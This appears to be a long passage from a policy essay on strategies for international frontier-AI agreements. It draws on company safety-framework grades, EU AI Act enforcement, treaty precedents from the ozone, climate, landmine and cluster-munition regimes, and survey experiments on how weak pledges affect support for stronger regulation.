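| Company | Seoul commitments | Framework published by June 2026 | EU code | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Signed | B− |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Signed | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Yes | Signed | C |
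| Meta | Signed | Yes | Refused | C− |
| xAI | Signed | Yes | Safety chapter only | D |
| Z.ai | Signed | No | No public position | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No | No public position | D− |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | No public position | F |
| Mistral | Signed | No | Signed | F |

Mistral signed both the Seoul text and the EU code and received the lowest possible grade, while Meta refused the EU code and came fourth. Z.ai, which signed at Seoul, did no better than Alibaba, which didn't. Nine companies are too few for statistics, but their signatures are a poor guide to how carefully they manage severe risks.

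Companies have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them for general-purpose AI models only from 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

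Laws can be weakened too. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the EU has postponed its separate rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But a legislature has to vote on such a delay in public, while xAI could delete its thresholds between a draft and a final version.

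Tying a company's promises to the law can also make them vaguer. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to write one that is hard to violate. The EU code reduces this problem by specifying what a framework must cover. The AI Office can also ask for unpublished material, such as internal records that Wang and the other scorers never saw, to find out whether a promise changed anything.

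## How strong treaties grew from weak texts or small groups

Advocates who accept a weak text usually hope to strengthen it later, and those who start with a strong text and a few governments hope that others will join. Both approaches have worked for some environmental and arms treaties and failed for others with much the same design.

### From Vienna to Montreal

In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention obliged its members to share research and take "appropriate measures", but it did not limit any chemical. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted limits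 but could not agree with the European Community on what kind. They secured a resolution that reopened talks on a protocol, with a target date of 1987.

Governments kept to that date, unlike the ministers in Seoul, who had hoped to propose risk thresholds before the next AI summit but did not. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1999. In 1990 the members decided to end both by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Every UN member state has since joined, and they have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals the protocol controls. A 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that ozone would recover to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040.

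New science, which popular accounts give much of the credit, probably did more to tighten the Montreal agreement later than to get it signed. Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which newspapers soon called the ozone hole. The report alarmed the public, but scientists had not yet established the cause when governments signed in Montreal. The results of research flights over Antarctica came out two weeks later. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA blamed CFCs and reported losses over the northern hemisphere too. Within days DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

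DuPont could afford to, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The United States also stood to gain from acting, whatever other countries did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Montreal cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. It valued the benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States cut alone and $3.6 trillion if the other members did too. Both benefit figures depend on how the agency valued lives saved decades later, but even if it overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the cuts would still have been worth making alone.

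The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. Within a year after it took effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and they later banned imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. This kept manufacturers from escaping the limits by moving to a non-member country and selling back to members. The protocol took effect only once at least eleven countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the founders knew that most of their competitors would face the same limits. Developing countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund to cover their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

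Members can also tighten the schedule for any chemical the protocol already covers, without negotiating a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, and the new schedule binds even those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In practice, members have adjusted schedules by consensus, but a government that knows the others can outvote it has less to gain from holding out. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to lower a computing threshold or lengthen a list of required tests.

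The weak Vienna text's contribution is harder to judge. It gave governments a forum and a date, but the United States and Sweden had already restricted CFC spray cans in the late 1970s and would probably have pressed for international limits without it.

### The same design for the climate

In 1992 governments adopted a framework convention on climate change, in which industrial countries agreed to aim to return their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for those countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, but none for developing countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada, far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were over 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the framework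 convention.

The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, two years before the convention, so governments had plenty of scientific warning this time. But they were trying to limit the fuels that ran most of their economies, with no cheap substitute ready, and a country that cut its emissions paid the whole cost while most of the benefit went to others. Kyoto placed no trade limits on countries outside the treaty. The EU's carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement, which loosely resembles Montreal's trade rules, began to apply only in 2026. The members of the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a few oil exporters can block a stronger text.

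Emissions might have grown faster without these treaties, and cheap solar panels and batteries now help the climate in some of the ways DuPont's substitutes helped the ozone layer. Still, governments followed a weak framework with a protocol in both cases, so that sequence can't explain why the ozone treaties worked so much better.

Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, which makes it easier to know whom to regulate. But those producers have more to lose than CFC makers did, and in that respect frontier AI is closer to fossil fuels. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could not give up frontier models and carry on with the rest of its business, because most of its business depends on them.

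### Landmines and cluster munitions

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 1980 that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons, works by consensus. In May 1996 its members finished a review that tightened the rules on landmines without banning them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They negotiated the ban in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, and the others refused. 122 governments signed the treaty in December 1997.

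The ban on cluster munitions followed the same pattern, and MAG, a charity that clears mines, says the earlier treaty inspired it. When CCW members could not agree in 2006 to negotiate on these weapons, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. Within sixteen months, they had agreed on a treaty and won over Britain. In 2017, a majority of states used the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons.

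| | Landmines (1997) | Cluster munitions (2008) | Nuclear weapons (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 | 112 | More than 70 |
| Main absentees | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, Ukraine | All nine nuclear-armed states and all of NATO |
| Withdrawals | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | Lithuania | None |

Members of the cluster munitions ban have kept to it. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any member since it joined. That record alone could be a selection effect, since many members never owned such weapons. But 42 members have together destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions, containing 179 million bomblets. Some of those governments might have scrapped ageing stock anyway, but probably not all of it, so the treaty seems to have required real change from them.

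Supporters of both bans also hoped to stigmatise the weapons so strongly that countries outside the treaties would give them up. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the landmine ban with a drop in production and a virtual end to transfers. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States, which stayed outside the ban, made no new banned mines, used none apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and exported none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It also paid for more humanitarian demining than any other country.

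The export policy is weaker evidence for the treaty than it looks. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), which tracks both bans for the campaigns behind them, the shipments to Ukraine broke a 32-year American moratorium. The moratorium must date from about 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty can't have caused it, though it may have helped later presidents to keep it. The wider restraint ended too on 2 December 2025, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the previous administration's limits and let commanders decide where to use "non-persistent" mines, which the treaty also bans.

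Countries outside the cluster munitions ban have changed course in a similar way. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). In September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). According to the same report, there are signs that North Korea has supplied them to Russia. DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation, lists confirmed use since the start of 2025 by Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which has joined the ban. Stigma seems to have restrained outsiders mainly while they had little need for the weapons.

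Casualty figures are a poor measure of how well either ban works. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. Myanmar, which had the most casualties, has never joined the landmine ban. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half because people were returning to land that armies had mined years before.

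### Why five members left

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions ban, according to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). Lithuania cited Russia's use of the weapons and its need for every available deterrent, as Brussels Signal's *Lithuania officially pulls out of international convention banning cluster bombs* (2025) reports. Between 27 June and 20 August 2025, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland gave the required six months' notice that they would leave the landmine ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

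Ukraine could not leave in this way, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war. Ukraine announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members ruled that the text does not allow that either. They responded more mildly to the five departures, expressing "regret". The group had left a consensus forum to escape weak language, but New Zealand, speaking for itself and four other countries, now complained that the group's own wording was too weak to reflect the damage.

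The five countries that left all border Russia or its ally Belarus. While Russia seemed unlikely to invade, they lost little by giving up mines and gained the good opinion of their allies. After 2022, they were going without a weapon that Russia, now a likely attacker, was using on a large scale in Ukraine. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, eight months before its president and prime minister helped launch the Call for Control. A government can sincerely want international limits on a technology and still refuse to be bound by them when it thinks a country outside the agreement threatens its survival.

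No country has left the nuclear ban treaty, but members have so far had to change little to comply with it. South Africa had dismantled its bombs by the early 1990s and Kazakhstan had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory by 1995, more than twenty years before the treaty existed. Most other members never had nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations and have continued to modernise their arsenals, and the treaty has not yet made its members safer from nuclear war. Supporters reply that it is meant to change opinion over decades, and that some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons.

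### Admitting states in order of willingness

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued for starting an agreement with the most willing states and admitting the rest in order of willingness, rather than founding it with everyone and hoping that membership would make reluctant governments keener. They argued that groups built this way can end up with deeper cooperation than groups of the same size that admitted everyone at the start.

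A simplified example shows how this could happen. Five states are considering a rule on testing AI models, and the rule's strictness can range from 0 to 10. Their preferred levels are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, but the same rule will apply to every member. The founders choose it by simple majority, but changing it later takes two-thirds of the votes.

If all five states found the group, they settle on 6, the middle preference. If the three most willing found it, they settle on 8. The state that prefers 4 must then accept a rule of 8 or stay outside, and it joins if it values membership more than it dislikes the extra strictness. Suppose the last state later joins for the same reason. Three of the five members would now like a weaker rule, but they need four votes to get one. The group now has the same members as if all five had founded it, but its rule is 8 instead of 6.

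The strict level is protected because changing it takes a two-thirds vote. If a simple majority could change it, the three less willing members would lower it to 6 as soon as the last of them joined. Founders who want to protect a strict text therefore have to agree on the two-thirds requirement before they admit anyone reluctant, because afterwards the newcomers can refuse it. The European Union protects its rules partly by requiring each new member to adopt existing EU law, with some transitional periods. It has grown from six members to 27 under this requirement, which applicants accept because they want access to the market and the budget.

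The example assumes that members get a benefit that outsiders cannot. When outsiders share the benefit, as they do with cleaner air or a lower risk of an AI catastrophe, a reluctant state can wait instead of joining. If duties can differ between members, Gilligan's argument also applies, and the founders lose less by admitting a reluctant state early. A voting rule also cannot stop members from leaving. All five states that left the landmine ban had joined after it took effect in 1999, Finland and Poland as late as 2012. None of them had weakened the text, but they left as soon as it constrained them.

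Admitting the most willing governments first has a further drawback for AI, because the least willing governments are among the most important. The group could add members for years without including anyone who trains a leading model.

### Autonomous weapons: whether to stay in Geneva

Advocates now face a choice between these routes over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The CCW's members decided in 2013 to start discussing them. In December 2021 a review conference ended without agreement to negotiate new law, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, accused a minority including the United States and Russia of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". Two years later, members told a group of experts to work out possible elements of an agreement. According to a United Nations transcript,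 the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

Campaigners wanted the next review conference, in Geneva in November, to go much further. Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that states "must mandate negotiations on a legal instrument". The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), saw a chance to begin negotiating a new protocol to the CCW. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to limit autonomous weapons.

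On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Guterres and many governments had wanted binding rules, and Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting to negotiate them. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that governments had settled for a 14th year of talk. American and Russian opposition watered down the result, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but also said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty.

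One argument for staying in Geneva is that the CCW's 128 members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, so a rule these countries accepted would restrain many of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. The CCW has also agreed a strict rule before. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used such lasers widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. That ban was easier to accept because armies could keep the lasers they cared about most, which were for finding ranges and guiding bombs. The experts' report gives the drafters agreed material to start from, and governments that left now would have to renegotiate much of it without the military powers.

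The case for leaving is that each of these powers can still block any text in 2028, or agree to one that allows whatever it is already building. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years." Armies are unlikely to wait, since Stop Killer Robots says they are already deploying autonomous weapons in places such as Ukraine. A country that has bought thousands of these weapons will find a ban harder to accept. Stronger action has majority support in the General Assembly, where 166 states voted in December 2024 for a resolution on autonomous weapons and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The resolution only arranged further consultations, so most of the states that backed it would not necessarily sign a ban.

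The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent for moving to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus, and a few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed it in 2013 and renounced its signature in 2019.

Leaving can also lead the holdouts to offer more in the forum they prefer. Once other governments had banned cluster munitions, the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have banned those made before 1980. About fifty governments rejected it in 2011, mostly because they feared that it would make newer cluster munitions look acceptable. They protected the strength of their own treaty, but the large military powers kept all their cluster munitions, some of which the protocol would have required them to give up.

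An autonomous weapons ban would be harder to police than either of the treaties it is modelled on. Campaigners could photograph an unexploded M85 submunition in a Lebanese field and show who had made it. But two identical drones may differ only in whether a person approved the strike, and investigators can't learn that from the wreckage or the victims' families. It would therefore be harder to shame countries outside the treaty, and harder for members to trust one another.

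The seven countries could reasonably stay in the Geneva talks until 2028 while drafting a complete treaty with the governments that want one. They could announce now that they will take it to the General Assembly if the talks produce only voluntary rules. This would delay them by two years, though they would need some of that time to negotiate even if they left immediately. It would also give the United States and Russia a reason to bargain, which they currently lack.

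### What members can do while the holdouts stay out

The treaties that worked best benefited their members, or let them put pressure on outsiders, even while the main holdouts stayed out. The first countries to cut CFCs protected their own citizens' health and could keep outsiders' products out of their markets. Countries that cleared their minefields made their land safer whatever Russia did, until the danger of invasion gave some a reason to want mines again. Under Kyoto, a country that cut its emissions alone got little in return and had no way to penalise those that did not. Members of the nuclear ban treaty have had the same problems.

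The United States and China signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call, so an agreement on frontier AI would probably have to begin without them. Some duties would still be worthwhile. A bank or hospital in a member state is safer if a competent tester has examined the model it uses, even when nobody else requires the test. Members that share accident reports can learn from one another's failures. But a model that escapes human control in California or Hangzhou could harm people everywhere, so governments that halted dangerous training while American and Chinese companies carried on would be little safer than they are now, much like members of the nuclear ban.

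Members could put pressure on the American companies by setting conditions for access to their markets. The EU code of practice shows that most of those companies will accept some duties to keep selling in Europe, and Macron has proposed a similar condition for the Paris Call. This works less well on Chinese developers that publish models for anyone to download, since people can copy a model without its maker entering the market. A member could forbid its companies to use such a model, but that would not restrict its training.

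A few likely members are also home to suppliers that frontier developers can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials and tools used with them. The Dutch and Japanese governments both signed the Paris Call, and in principle they could block exports to chipmakers that sell to developers outside an agreement. That would be a stronger threat than Montreal's trade limits, because the outsiders would have nowhere else to buy.

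The threat would be hard to use in practice. ASML's machines contain American parts, which the United States could withhold, and both countries rely on the United States for their defence. The Netherlands already refuses to sell its best machines to China, at American urging, so it has little left to threaten China with. The chips in existing data centres would also keep working for years. A supply threat might delay the next generation of models, but it would cause a serious quarrel with an ally.

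American politics may be a more promising source of pressure. In the 1980s American CFC producers came to support international limits partly because they feared that Congress or the courts would restrict them alone, to the advantage of European rivals. AI companies that must already obey safety laws in California and New York could likewise support international limits that would also bind their Chinese rivals. Or they could ask Congress to override the state laws.

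Governments could allow for this uncertainty by setting different starting conditions for different duties. Testing, incident reports and whistleblower protection could apply as soon as a few states ratified, because members benefit from them immediately. The Montreal Protocol took effect only once its members accounted for two-thirds of the activity it covered. A halt on dangerous training could likewise wait until members accounted for two-thirds of the computing power used to train frontier models. No group without the United States could reach that figure, so the United States could block the halt but not the rest of the treaty, and the other members would not have to stop training without it.

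## What each strategy costs, and when each pays

The advocacy group that dropped its clause on failed safety tests may also have weakened voters' demand for a law, because ministers can present the mild text at home as their answer to public worry about AI, and voters may accept it. Researchers have tested whether people react this way, mostly on environmental policy.

### A cheap policy beside a costly one

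David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments in 2019 on whether a cheap climate policy reduces support for a costly one. The costly policy was a carbon tax of $40 per ton, and the cheap one was a nudge, a measure that steers people without forbidding anything. Under the nudge, electricity companies would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. When they could only adopt the tax or do nothing, 70% adopted the tax. When they could also adopt the nudge, 55% adopted the tax, even though they could choose both.

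The gap was smaller in a repeat with 800 people. Support for the tax fell from 72% to 63%, or from 46% to 38% when the description stressed its cost to consumers, and either drop could be due to chance. Across all the environmental experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, modest but clearly above zero.

Two of the later experiments are more useful to someone planning a negotiation. In the first, 1,208 people decided on the two policies in different orders. Among those who considered climate policy, 61% supported the tax if they decided on it first, but 43% did if they had already decided on the nudge. Support for the nudge was about 85% in either order. In the second, which surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on public policy, support for the tax was 76% when it came first and 59% when the nudge came first.

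In the last experiment, support for the tax was lower among people who decided on the nudge first (60%, against 70%), though this gap too could be due to chance. But when the researchers told them how little the nudge would reduce total emissions, support for the tax was 72%, and support for the nudge barely fell.

Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* and did not find it. They showed 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students and about 620 other Australians different mixes of climate measures, some for individuals, such as lifestyle changes, and others for governments. People who saw mostly or only the individual measures supported government policies as strongly as everyone else did.

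The two sets of results may be compatible. Ghasemi and colleagues asked people to rate measures, while Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein let them adopt one. In another of the 2019 experiments, two of the groups read about the renewable energy nudge, but only one could adopt it. Support for the tax was 26% in that group and 45% in the other. A nudge about retirement savings made no difference even when people could adopt it. So support seems to fall when people can adopt a cheap remedy for the same problem. In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues propose a broader effect, in which thinking about individual behaviour takes attention away from systemic reform. The Australian and Iranian results count against that broader claim, but much less against the narrower one. The narrower claim is the relevant one for a declaration on AI, because governments would be adopting it.

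### When companies promise to regulate themselves

Company pledges are a closer comparison for AI than nudges are. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on environmental regulation with voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

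This last result should worry supporters of the broad strategy. If only three companies sign a weak pledge, there is an obvious reason to pass a law that covers the others. If every company signs it, that reason disappears, even though the pledge is no stronger. Each extra signature on a weak text might therefore reduce the demand for a stronger one.

A voluntary scheme can also cause delays. In the formal model of *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility that companies will regulate themselves saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Critics of the AI industry suspect that companies understand this. In the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, managing director Sarah Myers West says OpenAI worded its calls for regulation carefully. The company asked for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which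 West says left out everything it was already selling.

Companies' promises do not always reduce support for a law. Some people see a company changing its practices as a sign that the problem needs legislation, and their reaction depends partly on their politics. Americans also distrust AI companies more than the environmental experiments would suggest. In Verasight's June 2026 poll, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third did not know enough to answer.

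The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that American voters prefer required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute favours regulation, and it did not test whether voters still want required review after hearing that companies have already agreed to voluntary review.

Another of its results looks more like crowding out. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters preferred a ban. When the AI Policy Institute offered a data centre with mandatory safeguards instead, support for the ban fell to 38%. These voters gave up a ban for binding rules, a reasonable compromise if the rules work. An advocate should worry if a summit declaration also lowers support for a ban but contains no binding rules.

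A company pledge may relieve more political pressure in Brazil, India and South Africa than in the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, found that people on average preferred government authority over AI to private authority, and international rules to national ones. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

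The experiments probably overstate how much a summit declaration reduces public demand for a law, because respondents considered two policies within minutes of each other, while most voters have never heard of the New Delhi declaration. Officials are a greater concern because they know about the declaration, may have spent months negotiating it, and would have to admit how little they obtained if they reopened the subject. The results for policy graduates and government officials suggest that expertise doesn't protect people from the effect.

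A campaign group could test this directly for AI policy. It could tell half the people in a survey about the Paris Call, tell the other half nothing, and ask everyone whether they want a law that requires outside testing. If support is 15 percentage points lower among those told about the Call, the group has a strong reason to criticise it in public. If there is no difference, the group can support the Call with less risk.

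### What hard demands cost

When a group insists on a strict clause, the worst outcome is that talks fail and governments lose a modest gain they could have had, as happened in 2011 with the protocol on older cluster munitions. This risk depends heavily on the clause, since numerical targets seem to deter governments from joining environmental treaties and monitoring clauses do not.

Hard demands can also drive away allies. The Global Call for AI Red Lines avoided the word "extinction". A coalition that insists on it would lose heads of state and institutions, and might lose groups that care more about jobs or children's safety than about frontier models.

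Access is harder to assess, because nobody can count the invitations a group didn't receive, and groups that still have access tend to believe it matters. A host with few places, as at the Paris meeting in November 2026, has little reason to invite someone who plans to denounce the result. An organisation that tests models with a developer's permission can also lose that permission. Access is most useful while drafters can still change the wording, because adding a date then can achieve more than a year of criticism afterwards.

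### Whether a radical group helps a moderate one

Some activists argue that a radical group is worth having despite these drawbacks, because moderates look more reasonable beside it. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments. Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, and then all read the same description of a moderate group.

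The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants. In the radical version, the first group wanted to end all human consumption of animals, or doused meat lorries with blood and in some cases advocated violence, or did both. The second experiment, on the climate, had 1,656 participants. The radical group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars, or did both.

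| Support for the moderate group | After moderate tactics by the other group | After radical tactics by the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |

Both gains are about a seventh of a standard deviation, roughly half the average effect in the carbon tax experiments. The radicals lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the radical group by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderates by 0.24.

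The most important result for a campaigner drafting a text is that only the radical group's tactics helped the moderates. A radical agenda by itself did not significantly raise support for the moderates in either experiment, and in the first it lowered support for the radical group by almost two points out of seven. If people react to AI campaigns in the same way, a group that merely demands a stricter treaty won't make its moderate allies more popular.

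Simpson and colleagues note that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast more likely. Outside an experiment, opponents would also try to convince the public that the two groups were the same. Surveys of 1,415 people in Britain partly address the first concern. After Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022, increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth two weeks later. But in six other experiments described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, also by Willer and Feinberg with Chloe Kovacheff, extreme protest made people identify less with the cause itself. Blocking a road outside an AI company could therefore help a moderate group while hurting the movement, and the evidence is too mixed to base a campaign on.

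A strict clause on AI testing isn't radical to most Americans anyway. In the Verasight poll, 80% of adults wanted the federal government to have the authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. The group's clause would also stop further training, but the two measures are similar enough to suggest that it wouldn't shock voters. Officials and company executives are the ones likely to find it extreme. They may react less to contrast than to the consequences of refusing, as the United States did over cluster munitions.

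### A rough comparison

The costs and benefits can be set out in a simple formula:

value = chance of success × depth × share of frontier development covered × share of the relevant period left.

The relevant period runs from now until a rule can no longer prevent the harm. Since the four factors multiply, an agreement that scores zero on any of them is worth nothing.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the broad strategy has a 10% chance of turning a mild text into a rule with a depth of 5 out of 10. The rule would cover all frontier development but take effect with only 40% of the relevant period left. The strategy's value is 0.1 × 5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose the narrow strategy has a 40% chance of producing a rule with a depth of 8, and that this rule would cover a fifth of frontier development and take effect with 80% of the period left. Its value is 0.4 × 8 × 0.2 × 0.8,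 or about 0.51. The broad strategy would need about a 26% chance of success to match it.

The result reverses if partial coverage is worth little. If a rule that covers less than half of frontier development achieves nothing, because the danger then comes from the other developers, the narrow strategy is worth 0 and the broad one still 0.2. The result also reverses under the less drastic assumption that value rises with the square of coverage. Covering a fifth of developers then provides a twenty-fifth of the benefit, and the value of the narrow strategy falls to about 0.10.

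The choice therefore depends heavily on what the rule is for. Requiring outside testing of models used in hospitals can help in proportion to how many developers the rule covers, but a ban on publishing dangerous models may work only if it covers almost every developer capable of building one.

A group with few members can still have high coverage, since only a few companies build frontier models. Suppose advocates seek a strict rule for a group that covers 60% of frontier development, and estimate a 10% chance of getting it. The value is 0.1 × 8 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.38, which is higher than the broad strategy's value even if coverage below half is worthless.

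The formula can also include crowding out. Suppose advocates pursue both strategies and the benefits add up. If the mild text lowers the chance of getting the strict rule from 40% to 24%, the loss is about 0.2, which cancels the value of the broad strategy. Some of the carbon tax experiments found drops similar to this one of 16 points, but they are weak evidence here because they measured support among survey respondents, not the chance that governments agree on a rule.

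### Which numbers anyone knows

Coverage is the input we know most about. Anyone can see which governments and companies have signed and where the companies are based. The exact share covered is less certain, because it depends on whether one counts leading models, computing power or users, and companies keep some of those figures private.

Weak texts have taken from two and a half years (the ozone treaties) to more than a decade (the Helsinki Final Act) to become stronger. Small groups wrote the bans on landmines and cluster munitions faster than either, though persuading outsiders has taken much longer.

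Depth is still an estimate years after signing, as the dispute over Article VIII showed. Any figure for the chance of success is close to a guess, because governments have moved from one AI summit to the next only three times, far too few to work out a rate.

The length of the relevant period is the least certain input. People who work on AI disagree about their "timelines", meaning how soon they expect AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Sam Altman said in New Delhi that early superintelligence might be a couple of years away, while other forecasters think such systems could be decades away. The next table keeps the other invented numbers and assumes that the broad strategy takes six years to produce a rule and the narrow one takes two.

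| Years until a rule would come too late | Value of broad strategy | Value of narrow strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.38 |

A six-year delay takes up less than a third of a 20-year period but all of a five-year one. An advocate who expects dangerous systems soon therefore has a strong reason not to rely on a weak text that can only be strengthened slowly, even if that method worked on a slower problem.

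Short timelines do not always favour a small group, though. If coverage below half is worthless and only five years remain, both strategies in the table are worth nothing. Advocates then need a group that covers most frontier development from the start, or a way to strengthen a broad text much faster. Incidents can speed up that strengthening to some extent, as they did in autumn 2026, but nobody can control when they happen, and a large enough one would be the disaster the rules were meant to prevent.

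### One text with two levels

Advocates can try to get the breadth of a mild text without giving up the strict clause. The forty governments would sign a common text, and the six willing to do more would also sign a stricter annex. For the common text to have any prospect of hardening, it needs a few dull provisions that seldom appear in summit declarations. For example:

> 1. "Frontier model" means a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. "Outside testing" means testing by an organisation that the developer neither owns nor controls.
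> 2. By 1 October each year, the network of government testing bodies will publish a report on how each signatory has carried out this text.
> 3. Signatories will meet by 30 November 2027 to vote on each of that report's proposals for strengthening this text.
> 4. Signatories recognise that this text alone does not make frontier models safe.

The definitions remove some of the excuses that a word like "appropriate" allows. A threshold on computing power will go out of date as developers learn to train capable models with less of it, so the testing bodies should propose a new figure in each report. They also need money and staff, or their reports will contain only what governments send them. The third clause requires the meeting to consider actual proposals. The ministers in Seoul also set a date, but they made nobody responsible for bringing a draft.

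The fourth clause, which admits that the text is insufficient, comes from the carbon tax experiments. When people learned how little the nudge would do, they supported the tax more, and their support for the nudge barely fell. A government that has signed such an admission will find it harder to present the text as a solution. Some hosts will refuse to print the clause, but campaigners can then say the same thing at the press conference.

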